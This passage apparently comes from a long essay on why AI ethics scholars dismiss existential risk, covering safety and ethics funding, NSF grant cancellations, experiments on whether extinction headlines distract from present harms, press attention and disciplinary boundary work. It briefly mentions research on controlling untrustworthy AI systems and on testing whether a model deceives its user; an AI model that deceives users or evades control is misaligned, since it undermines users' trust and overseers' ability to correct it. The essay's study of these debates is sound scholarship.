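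Foundation money mainly affects what scholars work on. Applicants have to show that a present harm is important, and may find it useful to say that it is more important than a speculative one. This incentive gives them little reason to claim that extinction is improbable, because a foundation can pay for a study of hiring software without believing that. But nobody outside the foundations knows how they would treat a grantee who began to warn about extinction, so a cautious research director might avoid giving such warnings.

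### The safety funders' money

AI safety's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

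The ten foundations in Humanity AI have pledged a combined average of $100 million a year, which also has to cover schools and the arts. Coefficient's largest safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, is 320 times as large as DAIR's award from Humanity AI. Coefficient also gave more than $70 million for two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, which is enough to fund Data & Society at its current size for about a decade.

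Other safety funders add substantially to this. *AI safety funder bulletin* compiles figures for eleven of them, many of which are best guesses. It lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million in 2025 and $350 million in 2026, and projects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The 2026 figures total about $1.8 billion, with some double counting because some of these funders fund each other. The bulletin also lists Coefficient at $400 million in 2025, more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because the two count different grants.

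The most widely quoted total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology culture and an opponent of the field. Weiss-Blatt had traced more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors by November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks was using the research to argue that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured. Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map reaches about $2.9 billion, but it adds projected sums to money already given. The funders' own figures are a better guide, although a donor who wants to attract partners and applicants also has a reason to make its giving look large.

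Early in the dispute, people in AI ethics and AI safety disagreed about which field had more money. AI safety now receives far more philanthropic money. That comparison leaves out university salaries, which matter more to AI ethics because so many of its scholars are professors, and the safety teams that companies fund themselves.

The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports 325 proposals for 15 grants on AI accountability, a success rate of under 5%. Most of the applicants were social justice organisations, so the figure is a better measure of competition among campaigners than among academics. Coefficient, by contrast, writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its giving. Twelve days after the first conversation about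 a new institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, it approved $10 million for the project.

This gives AI ethics scholars who already test language models an incentive to be accommodating. Safety money also reaches universities. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research and funded part of Kasirzadeh's work, made 27 safety grants totaling $10 million in 2025, by the bulletin's count. The average grant was about $370,000 for one research project, while DAIR received $500,000 for an institute.

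The incentive doesn't reach everyone. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Staff there explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed a call for proposals to spend more time on gaps that applicants weren't filling, which involves headhunting. People who work this way will mostly think of researchers they already know or read. They are unlikely to contact an anthropologist who studies warehouse workers, or a scholar who has spent three years describing the donors as an ideological movement.

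### What happened to federal grants

University scholars in the United States also depend on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of computer science. On 18 April 2025, the NSF announced new priorities and began cancelling grants that didn't fit them. According to its *Updates on priorities* (2025), the cancelled grants included awards on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice and misinformation. Projects that benefited only groups defined by race, sex or another protected characteristic no longer met its priorities.

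The agency didn't name AI fairness as a category. Researchers may still study protected characteristics when these are "intrinsic to the research question" and the work fits the agency's priorities. A study of whether a medical algorithm works worse for Black patients might qualify, but its author couldn't be sure. The agency says it has no list of forbidden words.

The cuts reached individual researchers in the field. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost one of three NSF grants more than a year early. Fiesler had thought that grant, which funded research on AI literacy, was the safe one. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported that Fiesler received no official explanation and suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the reason. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, other cancelled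 projects included a computer scientist's study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Others would have helped people recognise deepfakes.

The total funding that AI fairness research lost is unknown. Miller and Zimmer counted more than 400 cancelled NSF awards by late April. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports more than 3,800 cancelled or frozen grants for the year, with about $3 billion unspent, but this includes grants from the much larger National Institutes of Health. In June, a federal court in California ordered some NSF awards reinstated. To calculate the loss for AI fairness, someone would have to decide which grants belong to the field, using the public database of cancelled grants maintained by researchers at Harvard and the open-science group rOpenSci.

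That database suggests why the grants were cancelled. Slightly more than half of those cancelled by May 2025 were on a list of 3,483 that Senator Ted Cruz had drawn up, Education Week (2025) reported. Cruz complained that the grants promoted diversity programmes or "neo-Marxist perspectives". He objected to the politics of the research, regardless of what the scholars thought about human extinction.

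The independent institutes lost little directly, since government grants were only 1% of Data & Society's revenue. University scholars were more exposed. To replace the money, they can now turn to foundations such as Ford, which still want research on present harms, or describe their work in terms the government accepts. AI remains one of the NSF's priorities, so a project on "reliability" or "evaluation" may get funding where one on "equity" would not. These terms are closer to the vocabulary of safety researchers, but using them isn't evidence of what a scholar believes.

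### Whether the two fields compete for the same money

Two fields compete for money if a grant to one would otherwise have gone to the other. There is little sign of this for most philanthropic grants. None of the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* is among the ten founders of Humanity AI or the ten foundations that made the pledge in 2023. None appears by name among the 23 supporters of Data & Society either. If Coefficient stopped paying for AI safety, the money would more likely go to its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, than to DAIR.

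Giving has also grown on both sides. Since the letters of 2023, the public-interest foundations have raised their pledge from $200 million, some of which was already committed, to $500 million. This makes it unlikely that extinction warnings have drained their budgets. The foundations might have given even more without the warnings, but it is equally possible that the warnings helped persuade their boards that AI mattered.

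AI ethics and AI safety researchers are more likely to compete for donors who haven't yet chosen a side. Coefficient is preparing for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", and newly rich donors will probably listen to several people before deciding what to support. Those who believe extinction is a real possibility will find a study of welfare algorithms less urgent, while those who think it's a fantasy will consider safety research a waste. Researchers in both fields therefore have a financial reason to win the public argument, even though their present donors hardly overlap. However, the reward for dismissing existential risk is distant and uncertain, and the scholar who wins the argument may not get the grant.

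A few donors already pay for both kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $50 million for 2026 to community organisations, as it announced in OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*, and its safety grants come out of the same endowment. Here a dollar for one purpose really is a dollar less for the other. But a scholar who wants money from such a donor would gain little by calling half of its programme a delusion. A project that addresses both sets of concerns is a safer bet, so shared donors push scholars towards accommodation. (Critics who refuse company money would probably refuse this donor as well, because its wealth is a stake in OpenAI.)

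The clearest case of direct competition between the two fields came in February 2025, when the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would no longer work on bias or disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported. The institute had covered both fields' concerns from one budget, and it dropped those of AI ethics. A British scholar of algorithmic bias could reasonably resent this. But the decision came from ministers who wanted to concentrate on security, and a scholar who hoped to work with the institute afterwards would have had more reason to adopt its agenda than to mock it.

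In the United States, AI ethics and AI safety lost government support at the same time. While the NSF was cancelling grants on equity and misinformation, the government's AI Safety Institute faced deep staff cuts. By 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which now works on innovation, adoption and measurement, according to The National (2026). Safety researchers are therefore unlikely to have received the money the NSF withdrew from those grants.

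Together, the grants give scholars several reasons to study present harms but few to deny the risk of extinction. The largest and fastest-growing sums go to people who take that risk seriously. A critic with the right skills who publicly calls the idea nonsense gives up a chance at some of this money, and a statement against the speaker's financial interest deserves more trust than one that serves it. How much more depends on whether the critic ever had that chance. A specialist in model evaluation may have had a real one, but a historian of eugenics had almost no chance to give up.

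If grants are the main influence on opinion in AI ethics, scholars who test and explain models should have started to take existential risk more seriously in 2025 and 2026, as Coefficient's giving rose about sixfold. Scholars whose methods don't transfer to that work, and who depend on grants from Ford and MacArthur, should not have changed their views. If the scholars who test models kept dismissing the risk as firmly as before, money probably doesn't explain the critics' position.

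## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

The two fields share few donors, so extinction warnings probably cost AI ethics little grant money. But most people who called the warnings a distraction in 2023 were worried about attention and the laws that follow from it. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and co-founded the AI Now Institute, complained that June of "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problem regulators had to solve. A *Nature* editorial the same month argued that such talk "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". In October Joy Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), at Oxford, had already dismissed the warnings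 as "sci-fi" and asked readers to turn to today's problems.

These are statements about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them.

### What has to be true for one subject to crowd out the other

Nobody disputes that reporters, voters and legislators have limited attention. The distraction argument also depends on a less obvious premise, that extinction and present harms draw on the same share of it. A front-page warning about AI might displace a story about housing, and a reader alarmed by the warning may go on to read about biased algorithms. Richards and his co-authors feared that the warnings would distract people from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, which are not AI issues. The argument also requires that the lost attention change what governments do. Civil servants can keep drafting the same bill while another subject fills the newspapers for a month.

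*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs the argument most carefully. It lists four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: it attracts hype and investment, it lets executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, it helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for AI systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, the paper examines whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

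Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the causal links in the distraction argument and conclude that it is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives were influential long before anyone asked them about extinction, and tobacco and energy executives used their influence to play risks down. Politicians kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination might start by cleaning up training data, which a regulator worried about losing control of AI could consider useless.

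Much of their counter-evidence consists of single cases, and one governor's signature doesn't show what legislators in general would have done without the warnings. Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Still, the critics made the causal claim and had offered little evidence for it.

Critics gain if officials believe the distraction argument, whether or not it is true, because those officials will give more time to bias, surveillance and labour, which are the critics' own subjects. Critics also don't have to estimate how likely extinction is, because a distraction does damage at any probability. And the argument presents a rival field's success as an injury to people whom algorithms have harmed, which makes that field hard to defend in public.

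Some legislators have accepted the argument that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it also said nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Technology executives like the argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Meta was building large models and had an obvious reason to want regulators to look elsewhere. The academic critics had no such reason, so their use of the same argument isn't evidence that they were serving the companies.

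Safety researchers have a matching interest in denying any trade-off, since they don't want to be blamed for drawing attention away from victims. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people could take the danger of catastrophe seriously and still talk about present harms. Their position is reasonable, but it was also convenient for people whose subject had just become front-page news.

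### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

The best evidence is about the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

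In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions.

As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses the researchers tested across the three studies, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

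| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

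Only one of the seven figures is in the direction the critics predicted. In May, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter somewhat less, though the result narrowly missed significance. A larger sample in June didn't show the same effect. Calculations from the published figures show that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so there could still be an effect among British people, but nobody has tested for it since.

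Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whether or not they had seen the headlines. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if catastrophe means human extinction. Perhaps many participants didn't picture extinction when they answered, or gave any serious harm a high rating.

The experiments used five headlines, which is little exposure compared with months of news. Participants also rated harms on a scale and could give every harm a 10, whereas an editor with one front page or a senator with one free afternoon has to choose. (The researchers asked for rankings in the first two studies as well, but their published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings.) The experiments did not measure legislators' time or foundations' grants. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes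 said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reads the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effect on official agendas, expertise and funding.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose between messages about AI. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The eighteen messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. This result deserves more trust because it was unwelcome to the researchers, who want the public to take the risk of extinction seriously. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. If campaigners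 follow this advice, people who fear extinction will spend their publicity budgets on present harms.

### Searches, followers and news stories

People's answers in a survey may differ from what they look up. Swoboda and colleagues rely on data that Grunewald gathered in late 2023, a few months after the two open letters. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for critics, their organisations and the harms they study. Grunewald controlled for overall interest in AI, since ChatGPT had increased searches for everything related to AI.

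Grunewald measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much interest in a topic normally varies. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and those for algorithmic bias by 0.2, though the second increase could be due to chance. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Critics also gained Twitter followers faster in spring 2023 than before, and Whittaker, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around the time of the warnings or just after.

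Grunewald calls this weak evidence and says the causal model is not accurate. The model assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. A news event, such as a Senate hearing where witnesses discuss both extinction and bias, would break that assumption and make interest in one subject seem to increase interest in the other. The copyright figure is even less reliable, because most people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI. The data make it unlikely that attention to extinction takes much public interest from present harms, but they can't rule out a small effect.

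Extinction may also have received less attention than the critics thought. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both letters and after the UK summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through these events and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

News coverage shows a similar balance. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to extract 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 of the articles. Existential risks made up about 7% of the coverage, far behind societal and legal risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that about 21% of articles in both left- and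 right-leaning American outlets covered misinformation, while the safety and failures of AI systems were among the subjects with little coverage.

But in June 2023 a reporter who followed the subject closely wrote that the people warning of doomsday "currently command the public A.I. narrative" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*). Both can be right, because an average over almost three years hides a few weeks in which one subject dominated. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so outlets that charge their readers are probably under-represented. A proper test of the distraction argument would count stories week by week and check whether those about bias or surveillance became rarer when extinction was in the news.

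### What lawmakers spent their time on

The distraction argument is strongest for the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said beforehand that they didn't mean to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, but that existing international bodies and national governments could handle these better.

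Grunewald counts the summit as some evidence of crowding out, and so would I if the alternative had been a summit on discrimination. 

The focus on catastrophic risks at the Bletchley Park summit probably didn't take attention from present harms. Ministers called the summit because of those risks, and without them there might have been no summit and no roundtable on fairness. The critics might never have had the prime minister's attention anyway. International meetings also tend to concentrate on dangers that cross borders. Climate summits, for example, discuss warming and leave litter to local councils.

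President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini, who had complained that month about the loss of legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of both parties in Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy during the second half of 2023, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

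Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. All three witnesses at the second hearing had signed one of the open letters, as the critics would have feared, but one later hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. Leach, who shares many of the critics' views, thinks the hearings obscured present harms and traces this to three beliefs that senators adopted from the industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies have to win. Fear of extinction is not among them. Leach cites even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control, for his estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion. Leach was looking for the industry's influence and may have noticed it more readily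 than other influences, but someone who shares the critics' views also had reason to blame talk of extinction.

State governments gave extinction even less attention. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, while 44% discussed misinformation. The committees wrote more about benefits than about risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory, so present harms got less attention than the promise of growth.

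Events in 2025 provide a rough test of whether extinction and present harms share a fixed amount of official attention. If they do, less attention to one should leave more for the other. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February. Within three months, the British and American governments had both cut back work on present harms too. Officials turned from both subjects to security and innovation, so they seem to treat extinction and present harms less as rivals than as two kinds of caution, which they take up or abandon together.

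Narayanan, who has often criticised claims about AI's powers, wrote publicly after Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that the argument hadn't held up for policy either, because the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since the 2023 executive order, despite their reluctance to work together.

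No study has yet measured how officials divide their working hours, so present harms could have lost attention in particular ministries or meetings without anyone noticing. But a critic who says today that talk of extinction deprives present harms of attention is going beyond the evidence, and most of the existing evidence points the other way. Repeating the claim was more excusable in June 2023, before anyone had tested it.

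### The demand for a dissenting voice

The warnings may even have brought the critics attention, because reporters covering them need someone to dispute them. Whittaker had just given a keynote in Berlin when Meyer wrote about the debate in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. The article gave her as much space as the people she was criticising. Context also interviewed her that month, and she used the interview to argue for privacy laws and labour organising. Grunewald's model may also support this. It links a one-unit rise in searches for existential risk to a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender, compared with 0.3 for Russell and 0.1 for Yudkowsky.

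In a paper publicised by the University of Washington, ethicists blamed journalists for inviting "spotlight-seeking luminaries" to predict disaster. But journalists invite both sides, and a scholar who calls the risk of extinction absurd makes a better guest than one who calls it uncertain.

Interest in extinction can bring attention to present harms, as Gebru's interviews in autumn 2026 show. She gave a series of them after the resignation at Anthropic in September put extinction back in the news. In November, Duran introduced her as a winner of the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the alternative Nobel, and as the author of a new book, *Deep Unlearning*. She didn't sound pleased to be discussing extinction. She compared her situation to a zombie apocalypse and said she couldn't believe that she was "out with the press" denying the existence of machine gods. But she and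 Duran also discussed the environmental damage done by data centres, which many listeners would not have heard about from her if they hadn't been interested in the debate over extinction.

The award and the interviews show that Gebru is visible, but not why she holds her views, which seem to be older than the attention. An author with a new book gives interviews anyway. It is more likely that reporters chose her for her views than that their attention changed them. Showing that it did would require evidence that she hardened her position as the invitations increased, or dropped a qualification that producers found dull. One could look for this by comparing what a critic says on air with what they write for reviewers in the same year.

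The technology scholar Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. He mainly meant critics who believe a company's boasts about its product and turn them into warnings. That describes some people who fear extinction better than it describes Gebru, who says the product doesn't work as advertised. She depends on the hype in a weaker sense, because fewer people would be interested in her criticism if nobody were spreading the hype. A doctor who debunks miracle cures depends on them in the same way, and people don't usually hold that against the doctor.

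Of the incentives discussed so far, press attention most directly encourages scholars to dismiss existential risk. A foundation can ignore what a grantee thinks about superintelligence, but a producer who wants a rebuttal cares about little else. Most scholars in AI ethics never hear from a producer, though, so press attention can explain why the most outspoken critics sound so certain much better than it can explain the views of the field.

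### When attention rewards joining in

A civil servant who has to design a test for a new model can't do much with the advice that extinction risk is a fantasy, and probably won't consult the same scholar again. When a government consults on "safety", scholars who accept the term can try to widen it, for example by arguing that a model which discriminates is unsafe. Those who reject it may keep their independence but have less influence over the resulting policy. The summit on catastrophe at Bletchley Park had just one roundtable on society, which was a poor offer, but only people willing to attend the summit could take part in it.

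The Senate hearing that Leach lists as "Insiders' Perspectives" is a better example. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, testified there, as did Helen Toner, who works on AI safety policy and used to be on OpenAI's board. They had different worries, but both could tell senators how companies make decisions, and neither had to call the other's subject a distraction to be useful.

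How much access to officials scholars gain by talking about "safety" depends on what governments currently want. In 2023 the word helped them gain access in London and Washington. After it fell out of favour in 2025, scholars who had adopted it for access had little left to gain from it. If scholars soften their position to gain access, those who advise governments should have talked about safety more in 2023 and 2024 and less afterwards, while those who mainly speak to the press should have kept dismissing the risk throughout. The same person might also be milder in a written submission to a ministry than on a podcast that week. Many governments publish the submissions they receive, so this would be easy to check.

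## How disciplinary status rewards keeping apart or joining in

Colleagues referee the papers that scholars submit and sit on the committees that might hire them, so colleagues' standards affect far more of the field than press attention does. Researchers learn these standards early, often before they have an opinion about superintelligence.

### What each discipline rewards

Scholars in critical technology studies build reputations by closely observing real settings, such as warehouses or welfare offices, or by showing whose interests a technical claim serves. Nobody has built a superintelligent machine for them to observe, but they can observe the people who predict one, so they can publish a paper on why engineers believe in superintelligence much more easily than one on whether the engineers are right.

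Computer scientists respect results that others can reproduce, and they like speed. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. A forecast of extinction fits these preferences badly, but safety researchers can turn parts of it into tests of existing models, such as whether a model deceives its user, and publish the results without mentioning extinction.

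Philosophers can do without data if the argument is good. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists. Philosophers can also build a career on doubting the risk, and there was work left to do. Scholars had rarely set out the sceptics' arguments systematically, so Swoboda and colleagues had to collect them largely from popular media.

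Legal scholars usually start from an injury, a rule and somebody to hold responsible, an approach that fits human extinction poorly because nobody would be left to bring a claim. But lawyers also write rules for nuclear plants and chemicals before anyone gets hurt, so their training gives them less reason to dismiss a forecast. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, governance researchers, the group closest to law, rated four AI risks, including human extinction, as more imminent than technical or sociotechnical researchers did.

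If disciplinary rewards shape opinion, scholars trained in critical technology studies should be the most likely to dismiss existential risk from AI, and those trained in computer science the most likely to accommodate concern about it.

### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists protect their authority by defining science to exclude their rivals. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures in Victorian London, when scientists had few jobs and little money. The Church was keeping science out of some universities, so against the clergy Tyndall presented science as a matter of useful, testable facts. He encouraged an experiment to see whether national prayer lowered the death rate in a chosen hospital. Engineers had built steam engines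 that seemed to owe nothing to research, so against them he presented science as abstract theory, worth pursuing for its own sake.

Both descriptions were true, and Tyndall used whichever worked better against the opponent he faced. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Gieryn expects boundary work when a profession wants to expand into another's territory, to keep authority for itself by calling rivals "pseudo" or "amateur", or to escape outside control by blaming others for the consequences of its work. He thinks disciplines within science probably treat each other the same way.

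Critics of AI safety have called it pseudo-religious and detached from reality. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) uses a table to separate "observable" risks, such as bias and lost jobs, from "speculative" ones, such as extinction, and concludes that governments should turn to the observable ones. The same paper warns of an AI bubble, which is also a prediction.

Safety researchers do boundary work too. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, which holds that words like "justice" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The complaint is fair from someone who has to write the code, but it becomes boundary work when people conclude that whatever they can't code isn't a serious problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of the field, which includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from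 AI. An audit of hiring software would count as safety research under this definition, but they argue that the way safety researchers talk about their field conflicts with it.

People in both AI ethics and AI safety also change their standards to suit the opponent, as Tyndall did. Virginia Dignum asks forecasters for a reference class and data to calibrate against. But when computer scientists ask for large samples, sociotechnical researchers defend small studies. One told Bo and colleagues that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". Some safety researchers want AI ethics to offer formal, measurable problems, yet rely on theory when asked for evidence that a superintelligence would kill us.

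Each side may be right both when it defends its own evidence and when it criticizes the other's. Ten interviews can establish that a harm exists without showing how common it is, and a thought experiment can reveal a danger without showing how likely it is. Boundary work helps explain when people insist on a standard of evidence, but the standard may still be a good one.

### What co-authorship shows

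Roytburg and Miller made the best-known measurement of the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that contained the terms but belonged to neither field, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers.

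They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. For safety authors, 73.5% of links were within their own field, and for ethics authors, 68.2%. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link counted has a safety or an ethics author at each end. That suggests the mixed authors, about half the total, were either left out or assigned to one field. If so, the 83.1% makes the fields look further apart than they are.

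The labels are also broad. The safety terms include "robustness", "interpretability", "human feedback" and "testing", so an author labelled as safety may never have written about extinction.

According to the summary of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. The detailed results give a similar figure for authors instead, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting everybody else in the network, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

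They also report a more informative result. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, so there is a real gap. Yet ethics authors were slightly less connected to each other than to safety authors, with only 15.0% of ethics pairs connected within five steps. They look more like many small groups with few ties between them than a guild that could punish a member for disloyalty.

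Even a wide gap in co-authorship between the fields wouldn't show that status causes dismissal, because researchers mostly write with people who work nearby and use the same methods. Oncologists seldom publish with dentists, though each group accepts that the diseases the other treats are real. Roytburg and Miller refer to a "high social and professional cost" of crossing between the fields, but co-authorship data don't measure that cost or researchers' opinions. To track opinions, a study could compare what researchers wrote about existential risk before and after their first paper with someone from the other field.

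### How AI safety admits newcomers

A critic who considers joining the AI safety community has to look at how it admits people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, examines four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes advice on how to do the most good, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers from the forums at night. Ahmed and colleagues say many people follow a similar path.

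Little on that path depends on a university's approval. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the field as a separate intellectual ecosystem that has shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that people in AI safety are probably prejudiced against traditional academia, because they think much of the good research came from elsewhere. This suits a student with no reputation to lose better than a professor with fifteen years of papers on algorithmic bias, whose new colleagues wouldn't value those credentials much. We therefore expect accommodation to be more common among younger scholars.

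People can also join the AI safety field without sharing its beliefs, so a professor's presence there is weak evidence of what that professor believes. In a May 2024 interview, Shazeda Ahmed said that some outsiders came for funding (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). She described computer science professors who had used grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and who thought of the money as just another grant. Others told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

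Ahmed had been a researcher at the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton CITP's announcement of a talk on the study, so she was studying the rival community from the critics' side. Much of what her team found would also be true of an ordinary discipline, which has its own summer schools, prizes and shared assumptions. The study is still a good reason not to count a hundred safety researchers who learned from the same forums as a hundred independent opinions. The same caution applies to critics who trained in the same few departments and cite the same books.

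### What a critic would lose by conceding the risk

The study by Ahmed and colleagues and the article by Gebru and Torres both appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society. The editors told Hendrix that they had looked for papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, including one by Burrell that a conference had rejected. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from naming power or had found their papers too negative about the community. Contributors to the special issue reviewed each other's work.

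By this account, even computing conferences that welcome social scientists punish harsh criticism. The critics responded by setting up a smaller venue where their colleagues valued such criticism. Authors aren't neutral judges of why reviewers rejected their papers, and some of the papers may have needed work. But when contributors to a volume referee one another, an author who departs from the shared view needs approval from reviewers who hold it.

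A scholar in that circle who began to take extinction seriously could lose allies. Asked about competing visions of AI's future, Burrell told Hendrix, "We don't want to debate on those terms." Metcalf said the vision behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence was so wrong that it is "not even worth saying it's wrong". A colleague who estimated the probability of extinction would enter a debate that the group had publicly refused to join.

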